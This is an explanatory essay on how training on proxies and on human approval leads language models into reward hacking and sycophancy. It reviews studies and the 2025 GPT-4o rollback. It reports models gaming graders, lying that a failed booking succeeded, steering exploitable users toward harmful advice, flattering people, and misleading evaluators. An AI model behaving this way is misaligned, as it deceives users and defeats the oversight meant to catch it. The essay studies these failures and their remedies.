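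In an invented example, a model trains for 400 rounds, split equally among its environments. Each environment has a narrow trick that starts out a thousandth as common as ordinary work and gains 5 percent on it per round there. A general habit of studying the grader starts out a tenth as common as the trick and gains only 3 percent per round, but it gains in every environment.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Ordinary work | Narrow trick | Studying the grader |
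|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| 4 | 100 | 7% | 1% | 92% |

When the same amount of compute is spread over more environments, each trick gets less practice, while the general habit of seeking reward gets as much as before. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from an earlier toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. *Physics of RL* presents this as a hypothesis about real models. Neither the o3 experiment nor the Olmo one tested it, because neither varied the number of environments while holding compute constant.

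If the prediction is right, it complicates the usual remedy for a model that has learned a proxy instead of the intended goal. Developers normally add examples in which following the proxy doesn't achieve the goal. In a well-known case, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level learned to run right instead, and moving the coin would expose the mistake. But adding environments doesn't expose a model that correctly works out what each new grader rewards.

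### What better environments can do

In the calculation, the habit has an advantage only because the graders reward something besides good work. If better graders cut that advantage from 3 to 1 percent per round, the habit in the four-environment case ends at under 1 percent instead of 92 percent. Fixing the graders before training could therefore matter far more than making the same fixes after the habit has spread.

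Experiments give this some support. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a model in real coding environments that it could exploit. In unrelated tests, the model then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Preventing the exploits prevented this wider misbehaviour, and so did varied safety training.

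Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, did too. The model still earns the same reward, but cheating no longer defies its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it defiance. Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects on behaviour elsewhere.

The wider misbehaviour isn't inevitable either. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models, the models consistently exploited tests, but the summary's title reports reward hacking without egregious misalignment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a more worried view, arguing that today's exploits are still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resemble a general drive to do well in training and evaluation. It calls this analysis speculative.

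Reward-seeking would also make any of these repairs harder to evaluate, because a reward-seeking model tries to satisfy any grader it detects, including a measure held out of training. For example, when Højmark and colleagues explicitly stated the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the choice as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. A developer who relied on that answer would have concluded that the model prioritized users.

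## Human approval: can those who choose the next proxy see the failure?

Someone has to notice that a proxy has failed before anyone can replace it. This is especially hard when the proxy is human approval, because a model can earn approval by misleading people as well as by helping them, and developers rely on those same people to report problems.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

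OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each beneficial when considered alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

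A small change in the weights can change which reply training favors. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. The frank reply has the higher combined score as long as the ratings carry less than a third of the weight. Above a third, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model toward it.

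In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI considered holding the update back. It went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said users in the trial preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing.

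If OpenAI is right, its staff felt vaguely uneasy, and a proper test could have turned that unease into a reason to stop. But if the employees are right, staff had already identified the fault and the company gave more weight to its usage figures, which would fit the view that the owner's aim is to blame.

Users complained as soon as everyone had the update. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". That user already knew the right answer, which may be why the flattery was easy to see. People in the trial were mostly asking about their own concerns, and praise about those is welcome and harder to check. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

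### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Later that year it changed the reward too. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the published GPT-5 report describes a new training signal aimed at sycophancy.

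The version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. It had been the default for about a month before HH without causing a similar outcry, and it remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

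Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Neither source can show how often sycophancy caused the harm, because both started with people who had already had a crisis or suffered harm.

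OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. After GPT-5's release, the company examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including no one from this group.

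In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company judges success less by clicks and time spent than by whether people accomplish what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to something useful. People do return to useful products, but daily returns had also counted in favour of HH, so this measure can't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one.

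Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. OpenAI had reduced a harm that its usage figures didn't show, and those figures then gave it a reason to make the chatbot friendlier again.

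### Models trained on simulated thumbs

Some months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown a more extreme version of this failure. The chatbot started as a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked with users simulated by a language model, received thumbs up or down from them, and trained on the ratings.

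Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they heard about it.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

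The researchers also tried two remedies. First, they mixed safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved its scores on the standard tests. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but it began talking people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Travellers would discover a missing ticket at the airport, but they may never learn that the booking tool was broken if they decide to stay at home.

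These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users do this. The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users exploitable, and they acknowledge that the feedback in one of the four tasks was unrealistic. OpenAI's accounts describe flattery toward users in general and don't mention targeting particular users.

### Approval without correctness

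Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged whether the output was correct and earned bonuses for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

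RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made people approve of their output more often.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong output accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
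| Programming | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often when defending a wrong answer. The trained model's programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tend to write. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't being careless.

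In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later question how much of this came from RLHF itself. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward model didn't see the passages at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding right. In the programming task, the code had also truncated about a third of the prompts.

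Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the change of language model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was an intended part of the design, because human judges often have little information.

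The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF usually makes models misleading, but it doesn't change the finding that people judging the output accepted more wrong answers after training than before. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. These results suggest that training on approval teaches persuasion mainly when the judge can't check the answer or the model can't find a correct one.

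### Why an unnoticed exploit looks like convergence

A developer who sees only approval can't tell whether a model is getting better or more persuasive. Suppose a model is right a fraction c of the time, and evaluators accept a fraction t of its right answers and a fraction f of its wrong ones. Then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

and a rise in either c or f will raise it. With invented figures:

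| | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model becomes more accurate | 80% | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Model becomes more persuasive | 50% | 80% | 64% | 72% |

Developers face pressure to replace a proxy only when an exploit's victims notice it. OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after its release because users were ridiculing it. When victims don't notice the exploit, ratings stay high and few people complain, so the developer has no reason to change the proxy again. The series of swaps then ends early and appears to have converged.

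Replacing a proxy may even favour exploits that are hard to see. If developers remove whatever people complain about, the exploits that survive will increasingly be ones that nobody complains about. For example, the filter in the booking experiment removed an obvious lie but left subtle discouragement.

Language models' record over several years fits this pattern. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of them had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models almost never cite papers that don't exist. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. Users can discover that a paper is invented by looking it up, but they have little reason to check an answer that tells them they are right. Models may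 also invent fewer papers for other reasons, such as broader knowledge or access to search.

A study of personal advice shows how hard flattery can be to notice. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes the study, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers compared how 11 models and people replied to real requests for advice. People told the asker that he or she was in the right 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In a separate experiment with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI left people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make up. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent. Yet these participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again.

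A developer who relied on ratings or return visits would count that AI as an improvement. The researchers caught the harm because they also measured whether participants would apologize, which the participants weren't rating. People who expect convergence can therefore reply that someone who measures the right thing can detect an exploit even when its victims can't. But the developer first has to suspect the harm, and then accept lower ratings or fewer return visits.

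### How models behave in long arguments

Developers now test for sycophancy, and Anthropic has done so since 2022, but a short test can miss it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who argues for a mistaken belief over up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that rest on a false fact and 100 that rest on a stereotype, and counted a collapse when the tested model stated the user's error as the truth.

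| Model | False facts: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include some questions, at most 8 in 100, that a model got wrong before the user argued. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though it agreed with a human annotator on 88 percent of a sample.

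A developer who stopped testing GPT-5.6 Terra after five turns would have found no collapses on stereotypes. Some of the people in the *New York Times* investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day, although most people don't argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights work. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

Averages can be reassuring for a similar reason. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found low average sycophancy across 8,830 ratings of Gemini models. Replies that scored higher for sycophancy tended to score worse for truthfulness, although the same AI judge gave both scores.

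### Asking again once the outcome is known

Delaying ratings until after the outcome can expose a hidden failure. A shopper who buys a television on a chatbot's advice can't tell whether the advice was good until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings given after the outcome instead of right after the conversation. A language model simulated both the purchase and the rating, because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice would have been impractical and ethically difficult. People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction with false claims, but it can't influence a simulated outcome that depends only on what the shopper bought.

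The researchers then tested two assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to do, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet it, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that did.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
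|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second. This is good evidence that delayed feedback can reveal a failure users miss at first, and that training on it can reduce that failure.

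The method works best when the outcome is clear and comes soon. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who took a chatbot's side in a quarrel may never learn whether an apology would have saved the friendship. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would go undetected, like the chatbot that talked travellers out of booking.

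After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction. Return visits are a form of delayed feedback that is easy to collect, and HH had done better on that measure.

### Experts and AI help for evaluators

Experts can notice things that users don't. OpenAI's own testers sensed a problem with HH when the trial data showed none. By August 2025, more than 90 physicians from over 30 countries had helped OpenAI write rubrics for judging long, complex conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but failed to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. Tang and colleagues later tested newer models in long conversations and found many collapses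 that a five-turn test would have missed.

But experience alone isn't enough, since Wen and colleagues' skilled evaluators still accepted many wrong answers in the time they had. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Such judgements cost too much to collect for every reply. A developer can use them to audit a sample, but a small random sample will probably miss behaviour that affects only a few users.

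AI systems could check far more conversations than the experts can. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, AI judges easily detected dangerous advice and extreme political flattery, but they often missed subtle steering in the booking and advice tasks, where people most needed help.

An AI system can also write tests for a program, criticize an answer or argue the opposing side. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods hadn't tested them on errors that mislead people. Having an AI write tests looks promising for the programs in their study, because a program that passes a person's three to five simple tests would often fail a larger set.

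Evaluators can learn still more from a model's written reasoning. For the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply contained no correction. An evaluator who read that reasoning would have seen a failure that the user couldn't. But when Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. If training distorts the reasoning as well as the reply, the reasoning can mislead evaluators too.
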